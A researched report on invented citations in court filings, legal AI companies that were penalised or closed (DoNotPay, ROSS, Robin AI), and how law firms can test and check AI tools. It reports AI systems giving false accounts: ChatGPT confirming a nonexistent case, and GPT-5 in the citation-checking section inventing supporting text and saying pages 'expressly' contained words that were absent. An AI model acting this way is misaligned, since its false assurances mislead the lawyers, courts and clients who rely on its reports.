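Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from the database for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* In each, lawyers or their staff had submitted suspect filings, the latest in October 2025. She read the court orders and looked up the size of the 129 law firms and public offices involved. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The suspect filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%.

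These figures cover only the lawyers who were caught. We can't conclude from them that lawyers in small firms are more careless without also knowing what share of court filings they write and how often they use AI. Small firms handle much of the everyday litigation in the United States, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer had the same error rate. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before filing, but two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, are still in the sample.

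Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, thinks heavy workloads partly explain why invented citations reach courts. Lawyers in small offices often have too many cases and too little support, and AI appears to offer a way to cope.

### What the totals cannot show

The number of AI-assisted filings is unknown, so a rising count does not necessarily mean a rising error rate. Suppose American lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 300,000 in the next, and courts found false material in 200 of the first group and 360 of the second. The count would rise by 80%, but the rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.12%. The actual American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Use of AI also grew over that period, so AI-assisted filings could have become more reliable.

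Detection also changed after *Mata*, when judges and opponents knew what to look for. Charlotin now receives referrals and uses automated methods to find and sort decisions, so he can record cases that would once have gone unnoticed. His database still misses false citations that nobody checked or that a judge ignored or dealt with informally.

Cases seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the totals for recent quarters will rise as more decisions are added. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the database's 2,334 cases for earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then. Another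 86 late additions would bring the third quarter level with the first quarter's present total. The fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, which suggests a larger drop, but it also has the most decisions still to be added.

Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and that hallucinations are not a major problem. He has built a citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has no commercial reason to play the problem down. In February Elrod had said the problem was "getting worse—not better". She was looking at the number of orders courts have to write, which matters to an overworked judge even if the rate is falling.

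### Careless lawyers or misleading products

American courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations in their filings. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, whatever tool she used, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists. *Whiting* repeats a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation its lawyer has not read and verified. The lawyer in *Farris* accepted full responsibility. A product also can't be blamed for what lawyers do after someone questions a citation. *LeTennier* was a New York appeal with 23 fake citations. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, counsel filed many of them after learning of the problem. Counsel then told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate.

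Pfefferkorn agrees that lawyers are responsible for everything they file, but argues that sellers share the blame if they oversell their tools or hide the tools' faults. Many of the lawyers in her cases had not understood that AI could produce false results. She points out that every company whose tools the Stanford researchers tested appears among the 34 cases in her sample that name a tool. One product in the database, CoCounsel, was advertised in 2023 with the promise that it "does not make up facts".

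None of these opinions establishes that an advertisement caused an error. The lawyer in *Farris* said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and did not say that its marketing had misled him. Many of the other cases involve general chatbots that nobody sold for legal research. OpenAI publicised GPT-4's bar exam score about two weeks after the brief in *Mata*, so the announcement cannot explain that case. The announcement may have given later users too much confidence, but there is no measure of how many.

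The case against the design of the products is stronger. ChatGPT formatted *Varghese* like a real citation and then produced a false confirmation that the case was real. CoCounsel produced a draft brief with quotation marks around words that no court had written, and readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the words were copied from a source. In *Farris*, the lawyer spent six hours working on the draft without opening *Washington*. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias, and it is a predictable response to text that looks finished.

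If Charlotin is right that better models have reduced the number of cases, that also supports the view that the products are part of the cause, though it would not excuse the lawyers. A court deciding whom to punish can reasonably look only at the person who signed the filing, but anyone trying to reduce the number of false citations has to consider the tool as well.

The argument from professional duty is weakest for self-represented litigants, the largest group in the American data. They have no legal training, and many cannot afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription. Courts often let them off with a warning, but in May 2026 a Canadian court removed one litigant's written argument in an immigration case from the record because it contained six invented decisions, and a Florida appeals court barred another from filing anything more without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that free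 or cheap AI tools have let so many of these litigants down.

### Whether penalties have deterred anyone

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison expected publicity about *Mata* to "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. Courts have since imposed heavier penalties. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, fees and penalties came to more than $110,000.

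Such outcomes are unusual. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. Courts also differ widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals panel that declined to impose any penalty for false citations, over the dissent of a judge who wanted one.

A $3,000 fine gives a lawyer little financial reason to check her citations. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours she could have billed at $300 an hour, and an unchecked brief has a one in 50 chance of leading to the fine. Checking then costs her $900 and saves $60 in expected fines. Damage to her reputation and the risk of losing her licence matter far more, and 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. But no penalty will worry a lawyer who believes her citations are real. News of other people's penalties helps her mainly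 by warning her that AI invents cases.

Penalties and warnings failed to stop some lawyers. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers implicated in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. One of the *Whiting* lawyers was still working on the appeals when a federal court suspended him for five years for lying to it. The *Fletcher* lawyer had been warned about reckless conduct in another case a few months before she filed her brief. Lawyers who learned from a penalty, their own or someone else's, do not appear in the database, so these examples don't show how often penalties and warnings fail.

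Knowing the risk does not always prevent false citations either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware court ordered a lawyer in November 2026 to pay $2,500 over false quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

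Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly on the ground that smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", citing the continuous stream of new cases. Those cases show that fines have not ended the problem, but there might have been many more without them. The fall in cases in late 2026, if it lasts, would be hard to credit to the courts, since models improved at the same time.

Courts may have had more influence on what lawyers do after an error comes to light than on whether they check for errors beforehand. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, judges wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had been open about what happened. That gives lawyers who are caught a clear reason to confess quickly, but much less reason to check their next brief.

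Researchers could measure deterrence by checking every citation in random samples of filings from several courts, taken before and after some of those courts announced heavier penalties. If false citations fell faster in the stricter courts, better models alone could not easily explain the difference. The samples would also provide an error rate, which the database lacks.

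## Companies that were penalised or closed

In the cases about invented citations, judges punished the people who signed the filings, not the makers of the software. One maker of legal AI has settled with a regulator over its advertising, and others have run short of money or sold customers to a rival. The causes of these troubles differ, and some have little to do with the product, so the troubles alone don't show that the products never worked.

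| Company | What happened | Best-documented cause |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Agreed to pay $193,000; final order in January 2025 | Advertising claims without evidence |
| ROSS Intelligence | Ended its service in January 2021 | A copyright lawsuit that blocked new funding |
| LawGeex | Sold its enterprise clients in September 2023 | Not disclosed |
| Robin AI | Put up for a distressed sale in late 2025 | High costs and a failed funding round |

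### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay started in 2015 as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. By 2023 it was advertising itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and claiming it could sue anyone at the press of a button. The FTC's *Complaint* says that subscribers paid $36 every two months for help with matters from parking tickets to restraining orders. The company promised an "ironclad" demand letter for a broken contract. Its website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the robot lawyer's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's, but a high-school student had written the quotation for a part of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work.

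The service was much simpler. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then asked for any other questions or concerns, but it answered any reply with a message about updating personal details in the settings menu. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money, and a warning that failing to settle could be costly. A lawyer would have asked when and where the assault happened and how much the client had lost, because the answers affect the deadline for suing, the choice of court and the limit on small claims.

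Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that it did not do this, and that some other advertised features were not available.

According to the complaint, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. Subscribers complained that the service ignored important legal issues and produced unusable documents. The complaint does not give the number of these subscribers, so it is better evidence that the company had not tested its product than of how often the product failed.

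The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, had already tried to stop the advertising. It opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". The phrase was still on the company's website in March 2023. That June the company told the Bar that it had removed such claims from its website and social media, but the FTC found them on TikTok in August and in the Apple and Google app stores in November.

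DoNotPay made its boldest claim in January 2023, when its chief executive, Joshua Browder, offered on Twitter to pay $1 million to anyone with a case before the US Supreme Court who would wear earphones and repeat exactly what its program told them to say. The Court bans electronic devices from its courtroom, so the argument could not have taken place. Later that month Browder also dropped a plan to use the program in a traffic court, saying that state bar prosecutors had threatened him. The offer brought publicity but no evidence that the program could argue a case. DoNotPay could have tested this by having the program answer the justices' questions from past arguments, which are public, and asking experienced appeal lawyers to grade the answers.

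### Evidence before the claim

The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay and a settlement in September 2024, and made its order final in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made them. The FTC therefore did not have to prove that DoNotPay's letters were worse than a lawyer's. The charge applied the reasonable-basis rule from the FTC's 1984 policy statement to AI.

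For 20 years, the order bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product works like a human lawyer, or making other claims about its performance, unless the company already has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and assessed that evidence objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The rule covers any professional service the company offers online, including accounting and medical services.

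DoNotPay must also keep any tests, studies and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. Without that requirement, a company could run ten tests, advertise the one it passed and throw away the other nine. Readers of most advertisements for legal AI cannot tell whether this has happened.

The order does not specify which test would be good enough for legal work, and lawyers have no single accepted method. A good test would probably have lawyers and DoNotPay's program write demand letters from the same clients' stories, with the letters graded blind as in Vals AI's 2025 report. Such a test would support a claim about demand letters, but the company would also need evidence for the many other abilities that "robot lawyer" implies.

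The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to go further and require audits before and after DoNotPay released a product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear warnings that the legal advice might be wrong. The FTC (2025) refused both requests, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough to address the deception it had alleged.

The order therefore restricts only what DoNotPay says about its product. The company may still sell a crude letter generator if it describes it honestly. Ferguson (2024) defended that limit in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He voted for the complaint, warning that people who relied on the service's legal documents could suffer "ruinous consequences", but wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. He doubted that the public would benefit from enforcing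 lawyers' monopoly against a company that built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

His argument is reasonable for people who can judge an honest description, but weaker for someone who cannot afford a lawyer and does not know what a demand letter should contain. The rule also works slowly. DoNotPay began selling its general membership in 2019, more than five years before the final order.

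### ROSS and the Westlaw headnotes

ROSS Intelligence closed for a different reason. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded it after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. In 2016, when the American law firm BakerHostetler began using ROSS for bankruptcy research, news stories reported that the firm had "hired" the first AI lawyer. *Legal AI Pioneer ROSS to Close, Marking End of Era* (Artificial Lawyer, 2020) quoted a tribute saying the company had "captured the imagination" of the legal technology world.

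The "AI lawyer" was a search engine. A user typed a question in plain English, and ROSS returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It wrote no text of its own, so it could not invent a case as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS trained it:

1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each built around a legal question.
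2. LegalEase's writers based thousands of these questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors place above each opinion.
3. For each question, the writers chose four to six passages from court opinions and labelled them great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. The software learned from these examples which passages answer a question well.

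Thomson Reuters had refused to give ROSS a licence to use Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. That December, the founders announced in ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) that they would end the service on 31 January 2021. They said the lawsuit had stopped them from raising more money and they were running out of cash. LawSites' *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure of Thomson Reuters* (2020) adds that the lawsuit had hurt the company's chances of finding a buyer.

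The founders of ROSS had an interest in blaming Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, for the closure. ROSS still depended on investors after six years, so its sales did not cover its costs even before the suit. But the suit gave investors good reason to avoid ROSS however well its software worked, because the company might have to pay damages.

ROSS had insurance for its legal costs and kept fighting the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Andrew Arruda, said the plan was to win and "then build the team back up", according to Legal Futures' *AI pioneer closes in face of Thomson Reuters claim*. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that a jury should decide the main questions. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly all of them. He compared 2,830 headnotes with LegalEase's questions and the original opinions, and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could deny the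 copying. He also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because ROSS had used the headnotes to build a competing product.

Bibas acknowledged that the law was unclear and allowed an immediate appeal. At the hearing in June 2026, the lawyer for ROSS, whose product was a search engine, said the company had taught a machine "how to think like a lawyer". One of the judges asked whether the headnotes had been merely a "cheat sheet" or had helped to create a materially different technology, according to Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026).

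On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling against ROSS. On 2 December it refused to rehear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). ROSS's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

The courts were deciding whether ROSS could use the headnotes, so they did not need to measure how well its search worked. Montgomery-Reeves mentions that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS. That helped Thomson Reuters's copyright case because it suggested that ROSS could replace Westlaw. It is also slight evidence that ROSS worked well, but firms may have switched for other reasons, such as price, and satisfied users can still miss many relevant documents, as Bechtel's lawyers did with STAIRS.

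### LawGeex and Robin AI

In 2023 LawGeex, whose software had outscored the average lawyer in the 2018 contest on confidentiality agreements, sold a group of its enterprise clients to a competitor, LegalSifter. LegalSifter (2023) said the group included dozens of companies, 17 of them among the 2,000 largest in the world. Ken Adams was working for LegalSifter when he criticised the contest.

LegalSifter's announcement does not explain why LawGeex sold. General language models were starting to do similar work, which may have made the business less attractive, but LawGeex could also have had trouble with costs, prices or investors. The sale shows that large companies had bought the product and that a competitor wanted them as customers, but not whether the software was as accurate on their contracts as on the five in the contest.

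Richard Robinson, a former lawyer at the large firm Clifford Chance, and James Clough, a machine learning researcher, founded the London company Robin AI in 2019. It sold contract software and also did contract work for clients. Legal IT Insider's *Robin AI listed for distressed sale* (2025) reports that the company was up for sale on a marketplace for insolvent companies nine months after coming tenth in the *Sunday Times* list of fast-growing technology firms.

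An unnamed source told Legal IT Insider that Robin AI had just failed to raise $50 million and had lost around £11 million so far in 2025. That loss would be over 40% more than its sales for all of 2024, which were £7.7 million. The source blamed too many staff and offices around the world. Legal IT Insider concluded that the company had grown too quickly while trying to compete with Harvey and Legora, two better-funded rivals.

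The services arm was sold separately from the technology. By January 2026, Microsoft had hired at least 18 former Robin AI employees, including the chief technology officer and the director of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026). The hiring suggests that Microsoft valued the people who built the software, but it is only indirect evidence about the software itself.

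### How much a closure reveals

A closure is evidence of a bad product only to the extent that companies with bad products close more often than companies with good ones. Suppose there are 200 legal AI companies, half with good products, and that within six years lawsuits, costs and bad luck close 40 of the companies with good products and 60 of those with bad ones. Since 40 of the 100 closed companies had good products, learning that a company closed lowers the chance that its product was good only from 50% to 40%. If 20 companies with good products and 80 with bad ones had closed, the chance would fall to 20%.

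Nobody has the real figures, but the known causes are closer to the first example. A copyright claim over training data could have stopped ROSS however good its search was, and a company that sells good software can still spend too much on offices. Product quality matters somewhat, because weak software is harder to sell, and investors noticed that Robin AI's sales were growing more slowly than those of other AI companies. But slow growth may also come from high prices, poor marketing or a rival with more money.

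Raising money from investors is equally weak evidence that a product works. Robin AI raised $50 million in 2024 and could not raise the same amount in 2025. Its software probably did not get much worse in between. Investors were estimating future profits, and those estimates can change quickly when a competitor grows or money becomes scarce.

The *Sunday Times* ranking measured sales growth, not how many harmful clauses Robin AI's software missed. Average growth of 227% a year over three years multiplied the company's sales by about 35, but they would have started at only about £220,000. Likewise, the price Thomson Reuters paid for Casetext may have made business sense, but it did not make Casetext's advertising about hallucinations true.

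The DoNotPay case is more informative than any of the closures because the FTC examined both the product and the company's records. The half-page letter would be inadequate whatever the company was worth. DoNotPay also survived its penalty, so a reader who judged companies only by whether they closed would rank it above ROSS.

### The Estonian "robot judge"

Another well-known claim, about an AI judge in Estonia, had no seller. In March 2019 Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court? Estonia Thinks So* reported that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, to design an AI judge for small claims, whose decisions a human judge could revise. Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog* repeated the report. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* described the plan as a working system, writing that the ministry and Velsberg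 had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019.

In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article "misleading" in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, and said there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" for one. By then the story had circulated for almost three years. Advertising law offers no remedy for a claim like this, because it applies to people selling something.

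The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a procedure for collecting debts that accounted for about half of Estonia's civil cases. The procedure has a few fixed steps, and one department of one court handles every case. In 2022, software already produced the documents and tracked the deadlines. The ministry was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove personal details from published decisions.

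Estonia has since moved somewhat closer to what Wired described. A computer now generates payment orders for claims of up to €8,000 from the information the parties supply, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), and creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. People still check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor has received the papers. Like the British pension program of the 1980s, the software follows fixed steps and does not weigh conflicting evidence as a judge would. Under the Estonian courts' plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would also analyse evidence and help draft decisions, especially in standard cases, but judges would keep final responsibility.

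## Safeguards for using legal AI in practice

As the DoNotPay case showed, regulators act too slowly to protect law firms from weak products, so firms need safeguards of their own.

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, candour towards courts, supervision and reasonable fees (UNC Law Library, *ABA Formal Opinion 512*). A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence, according to Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*. Authorities in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have also told lawyers to understand a tool's limits before using it for clients. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that this guidance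 has largely ended the excuse, common in early cases, that a lawyer did not know AI could invent law.

### Choosing a tool

A buyer can ask the seller for the five parts of its accuracy claim, from the task to the conditions of use. The buyer can then rule out products with no results on comparable work, but still won't know how the rest will perform on its own files.

Choosing the newest model does not reliably prevent false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT model the same 92 requests for legal documents. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models tested also cited more cases per document,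 and more obscure ones, so readers had more to check. Models released since GPT-5.1 may do better.

### Testing it on closed matters

A firm can test a tool on its closed matters, where it knows what its lawyers found and sometimes what they missed. This can reveal errors, such as misread scanned leases, before a client notices them. But the old files are an imperfect standard, because the lawyers may have overlooked the same clause as the tool. If a matter ended in a published judgment, the tool may find the answer there. The firm also has to protect its clients' confidential information during the test.

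A small test is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If a tool makes no mistakes on 20 items, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a useful rule for deciding how many results to check. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given level, a firm needs about three divided by that level in checked results, with no errors among them. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free results.

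Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who has tested a tool on a subset of contracts and found it accurate to rely on it for the rest without reading them all. It also suggests that a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify less checking. National Law Review published a criticism of the second point, noting that the ABA itself calls AI "a rapidly moving target". A lawyer's experience from last month may be with a different model. The criticism is sound, but a firm can largely address it by testing the tool on a fixed set of closed matters and repeating the test whenever the seller changes the model.

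### Limiting its tasks

Controlled trials give some guidance on which tasks to allow AI for. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

A larger trial in October and November 2024 tested two newer tools. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, whose results first appeared in 2025, recruited 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The six tasks, which practising lawyers helped to develop, included writing to a client, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) explains that each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a product from vLex that searches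 legal sources before answering. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of six tasks | about 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

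Most of the quality gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool improved the confidentiality agreement the students drafted. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they were given. A firm could therefore reasonably start with that kind of task.

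Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students using no AI. Students completed about 250 pieces of work with each tool, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations were uncommon, but all of them remained after the students had reviewed their work. OpenAI and vLex supplied their tools free but did not fund the trial.

The 2025 version of the paper also reported that o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140%. If productivity means quality per minute, even the largest quality gain combined with the largest time saving would raise it by about 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72). The 140% figure may come from calculating a ratio for each student and then averaging the ratios, because a few very fast students can push up that average. The time savings are a safer basis for a firm's budget.

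The stage at which lawyers use AI may matter as much as the task. In a 2026 trial at Minnesota, about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into one memo. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro produced work 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. They also did better on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken students' understanding.

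Finally, every student had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited, because no comparison group revised without AI. Some of the best drafts also probably got high marks partly because of lenient grading, and would have scored lower the second time anyway.

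Some firms build limits into the software. Addleshaw Goddard's own AI system has no link to the big legal databases. It directs lawyers who ask it legal questions to the firm's research page, as Joanna Goodman reported in the *Law Gazette* in June 2026. This prevents one kind of misuse, but a permitted task can still go wrong. Goodman quotes a LinkedIn post by David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, who wrote that the harder problem is spotting a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the deal.

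### Checking the output

Automation bias makes checking less reliable than it sounds. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people follow software's wrong advice and miss problems that the software did not flag. An explanation of the software's answer can make people rely on it too much, but the explanation helps when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. People are less likely to over-rely on the software if they must decide for themselves before seeing its answer. A lawyer could therefore list the issues in a contract before opening the AI's list.

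Human reviewers working without AI also make mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the creditor because the debtor never responded. In 4% the court should have refused judgment, and in another 10% it should have awarded less. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen requirements to check.

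The researchers then built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the passage in the filings that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few that unaided students avoided.

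The gains were uneven. Assisted students noticed 94% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61% for unaided students. The assisted students did slightly worse at spotting problems with the debtor's address (63% against 68%). Both groups missed half of the six cases that lacked proof of who owned the debt. There were few defects, and court staff with four minutes and months of experience might respond differently. Even so, the trial supports showing reviewers the exact passage to check.

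Automatic citation checkers can do part of the work. Liu and colleagues tested them on excerpts from briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, with web search and a free database of court opinions, caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its alarms were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its alarms were correct. All but the weakest system found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. None reliably detected wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The checkers also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs filed before language models were in use.

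Finding a case is easier than judging whether it supports the lawyer's point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether 14 model set-ups could catch errors introduced into real citations from court opinions and briefs. Each set-up had the text of the cited source. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when an unrelated case was substituted. When only the page was changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

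This test shows whether a model actually reads the cited page, although a wrong page number is often harmless. In one example, a brief quoted a ruling that courts must read statements in context, but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence to support it. In about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, its explanation described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" containing words that were not there, which would have reassured a lawyer who read only the explanation.

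When told to check the exact page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. An ordinary text search is a simpler way to check quotations. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so a search would have flagged the error. The models Verma tested are no longer the latest, and current ones may do better. Checking citations also doesn't reveal whether a brief has left out an important case.

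Reviewers may check a tool's work less carefully if they believe the tool is accurate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, instead of none. If people react similarly, exaggerated accuracy claims that help sell a weaker product also reduce the checking that would reveal its faults.

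### What checking costs

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, questions the common claim that AI will make legal practice much cheaper. His argument is that the time lawyers save with AI creates a matching need to check its work, which may leave little or no gain. A lawyer can estimate the result for a particular task:

Net time saved = manual time − tool time − (checking time per item × items checked) − (expected missed errors × cost of each)

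Suppose the legal argument in a brief has 30 citations and takes 360 minutes to write by hand or 60 minutes with AI. The tool gets 5% of citations wrong. Opening a case and reading the cited passage takes six minutes and reveals 90% of errors. A missed error sets the lawyer back the equivalent of 600 minutes on average, including the risk of penalties.

The same firm wants an internal list of 1,000 contracts, sorted by which country's law governs them. Sorting them by hand takes 3,000 minutes, while using the tool takes 60. The tool gets 2% of the contracts wrong. Checking a contract takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error adds 30 minutes of work.

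| Task | Items checked | Checking time (minutes) | Expected cost of missed errors (minutes) | Net time saved (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | none | 0 | 900 | −600 |
| Brief | 15 of 30 | 90 | 495 | −285 |
| Brief | all 30 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Contract list | none | 0 | 600 | 2,340 |
| Contract list | 200 of 1,000 | 400 | 492 | 2,048 |
| Contract list | all 1,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 880 |

With full checking, using AI for the brief saves the lawyer only half an hour, and it would save nothing if each check took seven minutes instead of six. She should still check everything, because each six-minute check prevents an average of 27 minutes of trouble (5% × 90% × 600). When full checking takes all the time saved on a task like this, she should write the argument herself.

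Sampling is defensible for the contract list, where a two-minute check prevents only about half a minute of trouble. Checking 200 contracts takes about five hours more overall than checking none, but it tests the assumption that the tool gets only 2% wrong. If the true rate were 20%, the firm would find about 36 errors in the sample instead of about four, and could then check the rest. Without the sample, the firm would lose about 3,000 minutes and might not know why.

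The formula is slightly biased against AI because it treats manual work as free of errors. Lijo avoids this by dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors that AI lets through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three missed errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if the harm from each missed error is equivalent to less than 600 minutes of work.

A claimed speed-up can become much smaller once review time is counted. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. In 2025 OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When the company's researchers included the time for an expert to review GPT-5's work and redo what failed, the speed-up was between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

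A legal practitioner objects in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025) that Yuvaraj offers no new data and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a case where it helps. The Schwarcz and Worledge trials partly support this objection, since students in both saved time overall, even after the checking they chose to do. But the hallucinations left in the Schwarcz trial suggest that some students checked too little, and Yuvaraj's argument remains strong for court filings.

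### Signing

A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for all of it, including work by people she supervises. In *Cork v Smith*, an English case from May 2026, a junior associate at Pinsent Masons submitted inaccurate material from an AI tool the firm was testing. When the judge queried a citation, the associate sent an AI-written explanation that was also inaccurate. Goodman reports that the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations. The lawyers in charge did not know that the associate had used AI. At Addleshaw Goddard, anyone who passes on AI-assisted work must disclose the use of AI, confirm that they have checked the work and be able to supply the sources. Such a rule gives supervisors a chance to catch errors, but only if staff follow it.

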